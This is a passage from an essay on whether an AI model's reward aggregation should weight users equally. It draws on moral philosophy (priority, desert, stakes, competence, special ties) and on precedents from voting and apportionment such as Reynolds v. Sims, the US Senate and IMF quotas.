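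The right weights also depend on which kind of disadvantage they are meant to address. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives from people who are worse off now, and both from people with urgent needs. A rich person with a painful illness may have a more urgent need than a healthy poor person and still have the better life. Parfit sets urgent needs aside, but a developer writing rules for medical questions could hardly ignore them.

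The difference between fixed weights and priority also appears in machine learning. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited budget for human feedback. An AI model predicts the preferences of many simulated users, and their method chooses which predictions to replace with the users' real labels. The value of a replacement is roughly its expected improvement in accuracy multiplied by

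w_i (U_i + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Here w_i is user i's fixed weight, U_i measures how accurately the labels represent that user so far (1 is perfect), and ε is a small constant. Lowering ρ gives more priority to users with inaccurate labels. Ding and colleagues point out that the two priorities "need not align", since a user who is important to the application may already be well represented.

In one of Ding and colleagues' settings, members of a target group have double weight, ρ is −5 and ε is 0.5. A member of the target group with U = 0.9 counts for less than an outsider with U = 0.7, because the outsider's lower accuracy multiplies their relative weight by (1.4/1.2)⁶, or about 2.5, which is more than the doubling. They also prove that if ρ is low enough and a single allocation is best for the worst-represented user, the method chooses that allocation whatever the fixed weights are. But U measures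 the accuracy of labels, so a rich user with unpredictable tastes would get this priority just as a poor one would.

### Weights found after the fact

Almost any sensible policy can look as if its developer had used unequal weights. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for one type without being worse for another. If an assistant can mix answers in any proportion, every efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum of the types' rewards for some set of nonnegative weights. Mixing fills in any dents in the set of achievable rewards, so a straight line (or a plane, with more types) can touch the set at any efficient point without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

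Without mixing, an efficient option may not score highest under any set of weights. For example, if the options give two types (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), the last is efficient. But when the weights add up to 1, it scores 1.5 and one of the others scores at least 2. With mixing, a coin toss between the other two gives each type an average of 2, so the last option is no longer efficient.

Now suppose there are only two options, worth (4, 0) and (0, 1) to types A and B, and that we can compare levels of reward between the types. If the assistant gives the first option with probability q, type A gets 4q on average and type B gets 1 − q. With equal weights, the assistant always gives the first option, because the sum of the averages, 1 + 3q, is highest when q = 1. Under max-min, the two averages are equal, so 4q = 1 − q and q = 0.2. The assistant then gives the first option 20% of the time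 and the second 80% of the time, and each type gets 0.8 on average.

To find weights that support this mixture, we need the two options to have the same weighted score, which happens with 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The weighted sum is then

0.2 × 4q + 0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.8

for every value of q. The mixture maximises the sum, but so does every other mixture, including always giving the first option. If A's weight is slightly above 0.2, the rule always chooses the first option, and if it is slightly below, the rule always chooses the second. The weights describe the max-min choice but couldn't have been used to make it.

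They also depend on the options available. If the second option were worth 2 to type B instead of 1, max-min would give the first option a third of the time, and the supporting weights would be 1/3 and 2/3. B's weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.67 without any change in how much anyone cares about B.

A penalty for straying from a reference policy breaks the tie, but it doesn't produce the mixture we wanted. If the reference policy chooses each option half the time, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 still give a 50:50 mixture. With β = 0.1, the developer would need weights of about 0.172 and 0.828 to get 20:80. The required weights depend on β and the reference policy, so the developer has to choose the mixture before calculating them.

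Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for groups that each require a minimum average accuracy. If the budget can meet every group's minimum, there are fixed group weights under which at least one of the best allocations meets them all. Other allocations that leave a group below its minimum may score equally well under the same weights.

For this reason, finding unequal weights that fit a policy isn't evidence that anyone valued people unequally. If it were, almost every efficient policy would count as an exception to equal weights, and Shirali and colleagues' claim that exceptions are rare would be trivially false. Their claim is better understood as about weights that someone sets in advance and then uses to choose a policy. That excludes weights an analyst works backwards to find, like the Negishi weights in some climate models.

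### Whether priority counts need twice

Utilitarians often reply that extra weight for the worse off counts their needs twice. A meal already gets a higher score for a hungry person than for someone who has eaten, so multiplying that score because the person is hungry seems to exaggerate the benefit.

This is a good objection to some weights. In the income example, $100 adds twice as much welfare for someone earning $10,000 as for someone earning $40,000. If a planner who is already adding up welfare doubles the poorer person's gain because money does more for the poor, the ratio of the weighted gains becomes 4 to 1, and the planner has counted the same fact twice.

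Prioritarians have a different reason for the extra weight. They first measure the benefit, including everything that need adds to it, and then ask how much a benefit of that size matters for a person at that level of welfare. Nagel assumes in his example that the ill child gains less, so the reason to choose the city can't be that it would help the ill child more. Parfit thinks that resources usually benefit the worse off more and that those benefits also matter more. With the square root of welfare as g, the ratio in the income example is 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Including the additional factor of about 1.4 isn't an arithmetical mistake, though a utilitarian can reject it.

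The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism and utilitarianism differ at all. If we define a new measure of welfare, w* = g(w), where g is the prioritarian's concave function, then the prioritarian's score is the sum of w*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we should choose a measure of welfare on independent grounds and not adjust it to fit a moral ranking. Once we have such a measure, the two views do rank some outcomes differently. This seems right, but it is hard to apply to rewards inferred from choices. If those rewards followed the square root of welfare, their plain sum would already be prioritarian, and a developer who applied another concave function would unknowingly add priority twice.

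A stronger utilitarian objection concerns risk. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two people at 80 and the other at 20, so that each has an expected welfare of 50. A prioritarian who values welfare by its square root thinks either result is exactly as good as both people being at 45. This prioritarian would therefore choose a certain 46 for each person over the toss, although the toss gives both people higher expected welfare. That choice violates the ex ante Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem.

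A prioritarian can avoid this by applying g to each person's *expected* welfare, which favours the toss. But they then choose the toss knowing that they will consider the result worse than 46 each, however the coin lands. The conflict goes away if a prospect's value to a person is proportional to the expected square root of their welfare, because the certain 46 is then better for both people too. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on how welfare relates to risk, as in the dispute over Harsanyi's utilities.

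The objection is stronger when only one person is involved. Someone could reasonably prefer an even chance of 80 or 20 to a certain 46, and nobody else would lose anything. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarianism treats this trade-off within one life like a conflict between two people. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* agrees that the cases differ morally, but explains the difference by autonomy, which matters when we choose for one person and which a prioritarian can value separately. This reply is plausible, but it means the sum of g(w) isn't all that matters.

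### The gap between people

Egalitarians also have a reason to favour the worse off, because they think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit uses an analogy with altitude to explain how prioritarians differ. People high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Likewise, prioritarians care how badly off someone is, and they would care just as much if nobody were better off.

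Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know about each other. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 145. An egalitarian may prefer 145 for everyone, despite the lower average. Inequality can't have caused envy or domination here, so the egalitarian must object to inequality itself. A prioritarian can also prefer 145 for everyone, but without objecting to inequality itself. If g is the logarithm, the unequal world is only as good as one with everyone at 141.

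Parfit's "levelling down" objection is the best-known argument against egalitarianism. If an assistant started giving its best-served users worse answers and changed nothing for anyone else, inequality would fall. Egalitarians must say that this change is an improvement in one respect, even if they think it is worse overall, while prioritarians see nothing good in it. Many people find it hard to see how a change that benefits nobody can be better in any respect.

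The two views can still rank every outcome alike. For two people with welfare a and b, adding up square roots gives the same ranking as

(a + b) − (√a − √b)²/2,

which is total welfare minus a measure of inequality. Outcomes of 80 and 20 score 100 − 10 = 90, and 46 each scores 92. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that extends this to every prioritarian ranking, with a suitable measure of inequality. For such rankings, a developer would use the same numbers whichever reason they accepted.

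Other egalitarian rules do give different answers. A generalized Gini rule attaches fixed weights to positions instead of people, with the largest weight for whoever is worst off, the next largest for the person above them, and so on. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and a policy would change Able's welfare from 50 to 54 and Baker's from 100 to 90 without affecting Rick. If Rick is at 70, the score rises from 390 to 392 and the change passes. If Rick is at 10, Able is second worst off and has a weight of 2 instead of 3, so the score falls from 230 to 228 and the change fails. A prioritarian's verdict doesn't depend on Rick's welfare, but a developer who used the Gini rule would need to know how well off people are even when none of the answers affects them.

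## Extra weight for stakes, competence, desert or special ties

Being badly off is only one possible reason for giving a person extra weight. People have also argued for extra weight because someone has more at stake, knows more, deserves more, or has a special tie to whoever is deciding. Shirali and colleagues hold that unequal weights require strong justifications, but they don't say what would make a justification strong. Four questions help to test a proposed weight:

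- Does it rest on a feature that anyone could have, and not on who the person is?
- Do the rewards leave that feature out? If they already include it, the weight counts it twice.
- Does the reason for the weight also tell us roughly how large it should be?
- Could the people who get less weight accept the reason?

The question about identity comes from anonymity. The size of the weight matters because a reason for counting someone more may fit a weight of 1.1 as well as a weight of 10, and the outcome can depend on which one the developer picks. For example, priority for the worse off does well on most of this list, but Parfit left its strength to our judgement.

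### Stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests. Strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in national elections. When only one person has a stake, as with what she believes or where she lives, she should decide alone, so the same principle supports individual rights. They argue that proportional power also expresses equal respect better than equal votes do, because equal votes allow people with little to lose to impose a great loss on someone else.

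They add a theorem about consistency. Suppose three options affect three people's interests like this:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Person B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Person C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 4 |

With one vote each, option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1, so majority voting produces a cycle. If each person instead casts as many votes as they have points at stake between the two options, option 2 beats option 1 by 5 to 3 and option 3 by 6 to 3, and option 1 beats option 3 by 3 to 2. The cycle disappears because the margin in each contest equals the difference between the two options' point totals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the theorem for interests already transformed by a concave function, so the same voting rule can also give any finite degree of priority to the worse off.

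A person's voting weight in this scheme depends on which two options are being compared. Person B has 5 votes between options 1 and 2 but 1 between options 1 and 3, so no single number could represent B's stake in all three comparisons.

The theorem supports unequal votes but not unequal weights on rewards. A ballot records which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so the voting weight has to supply that strength. An accurate reward already includes both. The stake-weighted votes in the table produce the same ranking as adding up everyone's numbers with a weight of 1 each.

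A developer who multiplied rewards by stakes would therefore count stakes twice. In the earlier example, where 90% of users gain 1 point from a new answer and 10% lose 5, multiplying each person's change by their stake turns every loss of 5 into a loss of 25. The average falls from 0.4 to 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6. The developer would then reject the new answer, even though it does more good than harm when the minority's losses are counted in full.

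Sometimes the rewards leave out stakes, for instance when they come only from choice frequencies or when a developer has scaled everyone's rewards to the same range. A multiplier can restore the missing information, but it does so by correcting the scale of the rewards, and the aim is still to weight everyone's actual gains and losses equally.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even a precise measure of people's stakes wouldn't make a vote unnecessary, because stakes show how strong people's interests are but not which option would serve them. A developer may know that advice about parental leave matters far more to new parents than to other users without knowing which advice new parents would prefer. The developer can learn their preferences from comparisons between answers and use other evidence to estimate how much the advice matters to them.

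That evidence is never neutral, though. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that measuring stakes requires a general theory of justice, so two developers who accept proportionality can still disagree about who has more to lose. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby accept that votes should have different weights, but they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting them and defend a criterion based on personal autonomy instead.

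### Competence

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill (1861) makes the classic case for giving extra votes to better judges. When two people disagree about a matter that concerns them both, one has to give way, and Mill thinks it more unjust for the better judgement to yield to the worse than the reverse. He thinks everyone should have a voice in what affects them, because exclusion is an insult, but not an equal voice. He limits the argument to joint concerns, so people may follow their own opinion in a matter that affects only them, however much wiser someone else is.

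Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought we can do so approximately for large groups. He rejected property as a test and instead suggested university degrees, membership of a profession, success in a skilled occupation, and voluntary examinations open to anyone, however poor. He also ranked employers above labourers and bankers above tradesmen, which illustrates how easily a test meant to measure judgement can end up measuring class.

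Mill thought the number of extra votes given to the educated was "not in itself very material", provided that people could understand and accept the gradations. But he insisted that the educated must never be able to outvote everyone else together, because they could then pass laws for their own benefit.

For questions of fact, probability theory supplies the size that Mill left open. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), studied groups whose members have identical objectives but different abilities to identify the right course of action. Suppose that two answers are equally likely to be true, that both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and that the judges err independently. A judge who is right with probability p should then have a weight of

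ln(p / (1 − p)).

A judge who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no, so her "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 9. A "yes" from a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Multiplying these factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the first judge has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20, and the second has a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the better judge says "yes" and three of the weaker ones say "no", the odds are 9/1.5³, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of yes. She would also outweigh five of them, but not six.

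Equal votes can make a group less accurate when some members are better judges than others. In a group with one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 79% of the time. If the votes are weighted so that the best judge outweighs the other four combined, the group is right 90% of the time.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use this rule to combine answers from several language models. For a question with K possible answers, they prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy p is ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), if the models err independently given the truth. The weighted vote is more accurate than any single model unless one model outweighs all the others together. They also show that equal votes are optimal when every model is equally accurate.

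The formula only works for questions with a true answer, because p is the chance of getting that answer right. If half the users like short summaries and the other half like long ones, there is no true answer. The formula also gives a weight of zero to a judge who is right half the time, and a negative weight to one who does worse, since that judge's "yes" is evidence for "no". Applying it to interests would be absurd, because reasoning badly doesn't make a person's interests stop mattering or count in reverse.

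Brighouse and Fleurbaey object to Mill on similar grounds. Technical knowledge helps people judge whether a policy will achieve its aim, but it does not give them a right to represent other people's interests, and an expert may neither understand those interests nor want to advance them. Experts may still influence the result by persuading others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that extra votes for the better informed may be all right when everyone has the same interests.

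Mill's limit suggests that he saw the difficulty. If a fifth of voters are right 90% of the time and the rest 60% of the time, the formula gives each of the better judges 5.4 times the weight of each other voter. Mill's limit allows less than 4 times, since at 4 the educated fifth would have as much weight as everybody else combined. The limit would only throw away information if all the voters wanted the same thing, but it makes sense as a protection for people who want something different.

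A developer can respect both points by asking separate questions. To decide how an assistant should advise people with back pain, the developer could ask physiotherapists and other annotators which exercises reduce pain, and weight their answers by accuracy. It could then ask patients how much relief is worth to them compared with the time and effort the exercises take, and weight their answers equally. An ordinary comparison between two pieces of advice mixes the two questions.

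The Bradley-Terry model contains the same logarithm. If someone picks one answer over another with probability p, the reward gap between the two answers is ln(p/(1 − p)) for that person. Someone who picks it 90% of the time therefore adds 2.20 to the sum, and someone who picks it 60% of the time adds 0.41. Averaging rewards thus weights people by consistency in the same way that the theorem weights them by competence. For questions of fact, this works only if consistent annotators are also accurate, because a person can be consistently wrong. For questions of taste, as noted earlier, consistency may reflect how carefully people answer instead of how strongly they feel.

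People can also be bad judges of their own interests, as young children are. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest giving a share of such a person's power to a trustee who will look after those interests. The person's interests keep their full weight, and only the source of information about them changes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat everyone above a threshold of competence equally, partly because publicly ranking adults by moral competence would harm those near the bottom.

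### Desert

Many people think that a benefit is worth more when it goes to someone who deserves it. Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, describes two workers, Amos and Boris, who are in equal pain after a factory explosion. There is only one dose of painkiller. If neither is to blame, tossing a coin seems right, but if Boris caused the explosion through negligence, most of us would give the dose to Amos. The drug would help both men equally, so rewards that accurately measured how much it helped each man would not reflect the reason for choosing Amos.

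Kagan first expresses this judgement as a weight, which he calls a culpability multiplier. A blameless person has a multiplier of 1, someone mildly culpable might have 0.8, and someone very vicious 0.3. Suppose Larry has a multiplier of 0.8 and Tom 0.6. A gain of 10 for Larry counts as 8 and a gain of 15 for Tom counts as 9, so it is better to help Tom even though he is more culpable. Retributivists, who think that sufficiently vicious people deserve to suffer, would also allow negative multipliers.

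These multipliers fit the affine formula, but Kagan rejects them. With a negative multiplier, more suffering is always better, however much the person has already suffered, and even retributivists think there is a limit to how much suffering someone deserves. He proposes that each person deserves a particular level of welfare. From the standpoint of desert alone, a gain is good if the person is below that level and bad if they are above it, so the weight of a gain depends on how well off the person already is.

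In *Adjusting utility for justice* (2012, first published in 1995), the philosopher Fred Feldman uses desert to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it ignores justice. He contrasts Haves, who have always enjoyed a great deal of pleasure, with Have Nots. In his theory, the value of a pleasure depends on how much pleasure its recipient deserves, and people who have had too little in the past deserve more.

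In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius finds two incompatible ideas in Feldman's theory. The first, merit, is that a pleasure is worth more when its recipient is more deserving. The second, fit, is that a pleasure's value depends on how closely people's pleasure matches what they deserve. Suppose someone deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets 1. Merit implies that this unit should be worth more than usual, but Feldman values the person's life at −49, which only fit can explain.

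Arrhenius develops the idea of fit by adding a person's welfare to a separate value for how well that welfare matches what they deserve. Suppose this second value is minus half the gap between welfare and desert. Then for a person who deserves 50, each extra point of welfare counts for 1.5 up to 50 and 0.5 above it. Like prioritarianism, this rule isn't affine. Fixed weights can approximate it when the stakes are small, but a developer would need to know how well off each person is and how well off they deserve to be.

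Ingmar Persson argues in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) that neither idea works, alone or combined, because justice compares people with one another. If two equally deserving colleagues are each paid a little less than they deserve, and only one then gets a pay rise, the other has a new complaint, even though the gap between that person's own pay and what they deserve hasn't changed.

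There is also little agreement about what makes people deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal, and needs money because of illness in the family. People may agree that the employee deserves a pay rise but disagree about which of these facts makes it deserved. Some philosophers hold that we can deserve something only for what we are responsible for, but restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food seem to deserve compensation for an illness they did nothing to cause.

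If misfortune makes people deserving, extra weight for desert overlaps with extra weight for need. Matthew Rendall reinterprets priority for the worse off as the view that worse-off people have stronger claims, other things being equal. In 2000, Richard Arneson combined desert and need in one theory but kept them distinct. In his theory, the value of a gain depends on its size, how well off the person is, and how far the person is responsible for being in that position. A developer who used this theory and then added another multiplier for misfortune would count misfortune twice.

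Kagan's example is persuasive, but it gives little guidance on how an assistant's users should be weighted. His multipliers are illustrations, and his argument doesn't establish whether Boris should have 0.8 or 0.5. The painkiller treats an injury that Boris himself caused, and someone could give it to Amos without thinking that Boris's taste in summaries should count for less. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a similar point about prisoners, who may forfeit some rights but still have stakes in many political decisions, so taking away their votes is usually unjustified. A developer who wanted a general desert weight would need to judge every user's character, and few people would accept a lower weight on that basis.

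### Special ties and agreements

Parents have a duty to put their own children first, lawyers their clients, and governments their citizens. These duties seem to be reasons for unequal weights. But unlike need or desert, they give different people reasons to favor different individuals.

Suppose two lawyers each give their own client a weight of 3 and the other client a weight of 1. A settlement would gain client A 2 points and lose client B 3. A's lawyer scores it at 6 − 3 = 3 and recommends it, while B's lawyer scores it at 2 − 9 = −7 and opposes it. Both lawyers may be doing their jobs properly, but their scores can't both be impartial measures of how good the settlement is. A judge who owes the same to both clients would weight them equally and score it at 2 − 3 = −1.

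The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that duties to compatriots derive from general duties that everyone has to everyone else. We carry out those general duties better by assigning particular people to particular agents, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. The doctor's patients don't matter more than anyone else's. On Goodin's view, a person whom no state protects remains everybody's responsibility, so shared citizenship can't justify ignoring outsiders who have no one else to help them.

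Some people think that special duties don't derive from general ones. On this view, a mother owes her child more simply because she is the child's mother, whether or not children overall are better off when mothers favor their own. But this is a claim about what the mother should do, and it doesn't imply that a stranger should prefer her child to another.

These reasons can therefore bind an agent with a role. A union's assistant may work for the union's members, and a defence lawyer's assistant for the accused. An assistant that serves both landlords and tenants has the same tie to each group, so giving every client a weight of 3 still weights them equally. Special duties are also hard to express as weights. A lawyer who must keep a client's secret is not allowed to reveal it just because others would gain more than three times what the client would lose.

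Agreements can create unequal claims too. Game theorists study them with the Nash product of the parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed. In 1977 the economist Ehud Kalai examined a version that treats the parties asymmetrically, by maximising

(gain of A)^a × (gain of B)^(1 − a).

Suppose an assistant can give one of two answers. One is worth 1 point to A and nothing to B, and the other is worth 1 point to B and nothing to A. Without an agreement, A and B both get nothing. If the assistant gives A's answer with probability q, their average gains are q and 1 − q. The product is largest at q = 1/2 when a = 1/2, and at q = 2/3 when a = 2/3.

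Kalai showed that unequal exponents can arise from counting each person equally. If two people have A's preferences and one has B's, the ordinary Nash product for all three is q × q × (1 − q), which is also largest at q = 2/3. The exponents then match each group's share of the population. This rule still differs from maximising the expected reward, (2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q), which would always choose A's answer.

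Other grounds for unequal exponents need their own argument. Two business partners who put in 70% and 30% of the money may agree to exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and that agreement gives each of them a good reason to abide by it. But it doesn't show that the larger investor's welfare matters more, and it can't lower the weight of customers who never signed it. If a party has a larger exponent only because it can hold out for longer, the exponent may correctly predict the bargain without justifying it.

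### Hostile or misinformed preferences

Harsanyi defended equal weights for people but not for all of their preferences. In a 1977 essay he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum. He argued that utilitarians take people's preferences into account out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help that person hurt another.

Suppose nine people each get 2 points from a joke that humiliates a tenth, who loses 10. The total is 18 − 10 = 8, so the joke passes. If each of the nine would get only 1 point from an equally witty joke that humiliated nobody, Harsanyi's rule removes the extra point they get from the humiliation. The total is then 9 − 10 = −1, and the joke fails.

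Everyone keeps a weight of 1. The calculation excludes only the reward that the nine get from someone else's humiliation, and their interest in a clear bus timetable counts as much as the victim's. This seems better than the negative weight that Pitis would allow for a sociopath, which would also make the sociopath's wish for a clear timetable a reason not to provide one. The exclusion also satisfies anonymity in spirit, because it applies to malice in anyone.

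Excluding malicious gains, however, can make the rule reject an answer that everyone concerned prefers. For example, an answer might embarrass two rivals, each of whom loses 1 point from their own embarrassment and gains 2 from the other's. Both want the answer, but without the malicious gains the total change is −2, so the rule rejects it. Harsanyi's followers therefore have to apply the Pareto condition to people's preferences after removing the malice.

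Goodin named such exclusions in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*. He distinguished filters on the preferences that enter a decision from filters on its results, such as constitutional rights. He also argued that laundering need not override people, since they sometimes want others to ignore one of their preferences. A smoker who is trying to quit may be grateful to a friend who won't hand over a cigarette.

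Misinformed preferences call for correction more than exclusion. Harsanyi wanted to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Suppose an annotator wrongly believes that a herbal remedy works, so she gives 3 points to an answer recommending it and 1 point to an answer recommending a tested drug. If she knew the facts, she would give them 0 and 4. Halving her weight reduces her support for the remedy from 2 points to 1, whereas correcting her rewards makes her favor the drug by 4.

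A developer can't tell from a comparison between two answers what motive or belief led to it. A person may laugh at a cruel joke because it is cruel or because it is clever, and a developer who decides which can end up removing whatever preferences they dislike. Facts are easier to check than motives, but some cases are hard even when the facts are clear. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who support decisions that confirm their subordination. Counting those preferences in full may entrench an injustice, but discounting them gives the women even less say.

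The table applies the four questions to each ground for extra weight. The strongest grounds are stakes, accuracy about facts and corrections for misinformation, but all three improve the information that goes into the average, and each person's interests still get equal weight.

| Ground | Rests on a feature? | Missing from accurate rewards? | Settles the size? | Acceptable to those who lose weight? | What survives |
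|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Yes | No | Yes, if measurable | Yes | Weights for votes, or repairs to rewards that miss intensity |
| Competence | Yes | Yes, for facts | Yes, for independent judges of known accuracy | Yes, when everyone has the same aim | Weights for beliefs about facts |
| Desert | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | At most a modest adjustment where fault bears on the decision |
| Special ties | Yes, relative to an agent | Yes | Seldom | Yes, if someone looks after outsiders | Duties for an agent with a role |
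| Bargaining entitlements | Yes, if they come from an agreement | Yes | Yes, if the agreement states it | Only by those who agreed | Terms that bind the parties |
| Hostile preferences | Yes, of the preference | Yes, the motive is missing | Yes, zero | Often, since their other preferences count in full | Exclusion of the preference |
| Misinformed preferences | Yes, of the preference | No, if "accurate" means informed | Yes, in principle | Usually | Corrected rewards |

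## Weights in voting and representation

Shirali and colleagues state that unequal weights are rare in practice. Voting is a good, familiar case for testing this, because every electoral system has to decide how much each person counts, and politicians and judges have often written down their reasons.

### Majority rule

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only one rule for choosing between two options meets these four conditions:

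- Every combination of votes leads to exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- The result stays the same when voters swap ballots (anonymity).
- If everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, it wins (positive responsiveness).

A rule for choosing between two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness must be simple majority. Lecture slides by Hansen (2009), *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, go through the proof. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing every ballot leaves them unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for either option makes that option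 win, and further votes for it can't undo the win.

The theorem assumes equality, as the proof about weighted sums does. Hansen describes a majority rule that counts one person's vote twice and fails only the anonymity condition. The theorem therefore can't persuade anyone who thinks some people should have two votes. A two-thirds requirement fails neutrality instead, because it favours one option, usually the status quo. It still treats all voters alike, so supermajority rules are consistent with equal weights.

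### The equal-population rulings

A country can give everyone one vote and still weight people unequally by drawing districts with different populations. In *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Georgia's ten districts for the House of Representatives, each of which elected one member. The Fifth District, around Atlanta, had 823,680 people and the Ninth had 272,154, so a person in the Ninth had about three times the weight of a person in the Fifth. The Constitution says that "the People" choose the House, and the Court held that this requires one person's vote to be worth as much as another's "as nearly as is practicable".

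The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reynolds v. Sims*, decided four months later, extended the principle to both houses of every state legislature. Alabama had last reapportioned its seats in 1901. Bullock County, with 13,462 people, had two seats in the state's lower house, while Houston County, with 50,718, had one. A person in Bullock therefore had about seven and a half times the weight of a person in Houston.

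The Court argued that unequal districts have the same effect as a law that multiplied some citizens' votes by two, five or ten because of where they lived, which nobody would accept. It said that a difference between citizens can justify unequal weights only if it is relevant to fair and effective representation, the purpose of apportionment. The Court considered where people live irrelevant because all of a state's citizens stand in the same relation to its legislature. It wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres." In response to the worry that a majority might mistreat rural minorities, it said that the Constitution protects minorities in other ways than by giving them control of the legislature. The Court allowed small deviations from equal population, for example to keep counties whole, as long as population remained the controlling consideration.

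In 1963, votes carried unequal weight almost everywhere in the United States. Justice John Harlan, dissenting in the Georgia case, calculated that the ruling put in doubt the seats of 398 of the 435 House members. Those members came from 37 states where the largest and smallest districts differed by more than 100,000 people, at a time when the average district had fewer than 500,000 in nearly every state. Equal districts are normal in the United States now because judges examined the reasons for unequal ones and rejected them. This history supports the moral half of Shirali and colleagues' claim, that unequal weights need strong justification. It also shows that the factual half, about what is common, can be an unreliable guide to what is justified.

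Harlan also asked whether districts should have equal numbers of inhabitants or of voters. Here too, a commitment to equal weights does not settle whom to count. Suppose two districts each have 700,000 residents, but one has 500,000 eligible voters and the other has 350,000, because more of its residents are children or foreign citizens. The residents are equally represented, yet a vote in the second district weighs 1.4 times as much. In 2016 the Court allowed Texas to equalise total population.

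### Unequal weight through territory

The United States Senate is the best-known exception to equal weighting, because every state has two senators regardless of population. At the 2020 census, California had 39.5 million people and Wyoming had 577,000, so each person in Wyoming has more than 68 times the weight of each person in California. The 26 least populous states contain about 18% of the fifty states' population and elect a majority of the senators.

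The justification for giving states equal votes in the Senate is a bargain made at the 1787 convention. Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, each state had one vote in Congress. The small states feared that representation by population would leave them powerless, and a Maryland delegate calculated that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would hold 42 of 90 votes. James Madison called equal votes for states "confessedly unjust". Some delegations threatened to leave, and the convention broke the deadlock by basing the House on population and giving the states equal votes in the Senate.

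Alabama's legislature proposed a similar arrangement, with one state senator for each of the state's 67 counties. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal Senate could not justify such a plan, because the original states had been independent and gave up some of their sovereignty to form the union, whereas states create their own counties. This history explains why the founders gave states equal representation in the Senate, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it, since, as the Court acknowledged, almost three-quarters of the present states were never independent.

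The inequality has also grown without anyone choosing it. In 1790 the most populous state had about 13 times as many people as the least populous. A weight agreed for one population can become far larger as people move. The Constitution also forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

The European Parliament is less unequal. Its 720 seats follow *degressive proportionality*, which means larger countries have more seats than smaller ones but also more people per seat. The Treaty on European Union sets a minimum of 6 seats per country and a maximum of 96. Germany, with about 83 million people, has 96 seats, or one for every 870,000 people. Malta, with a little over half a million, has 6, or one for fewer than 100,000. Each person in Malta therefore has about nine times the weight of each person in Germany.

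The usual justification is that a small country needs several members to represent more than one of its political parties. If seats were strictly proportional to population, there would be one for about every 625,000 people, and Malta would have a single member. This argument supports a minimum number of seats, but it gives less reason to treat large and medium-sized countries unequally, since they all have enough members to represent several parties.

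### Property, contracts and abandoned franchises

In most companies, shareholders get one vote per share, so someone with a thousand shares outvotes 999 people with one share each. The justification is that people who have invested more stand to gain or lose more. Companies can also issue shares with different voting rights. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has one class with ten votes per share, one with a single vote and one with none. Investors accept these terms when they buy, so the weights come from a contract about a jointly owned asset and are not based on a judgment about whose welfare matters more.

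The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives each member country some basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. The quota, measured in the Fund's own unit of account, also determines how much the country pays in. The formula that guides quotas uses the size of a country's economy, its openness to trade and finance, the variability of its income from abroad, and its reserves, but not its population. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and India about 2.6%, although India has more than four times as many people, so the United States has more than 25 times as many votes per person. The argument for this is that a lender would soon run out of money if its borrowers could outvote its creditors. Because that argument is about incentives, it could justify the ratio even to someone who thinks an Indian's interests matter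 as much as an American's.

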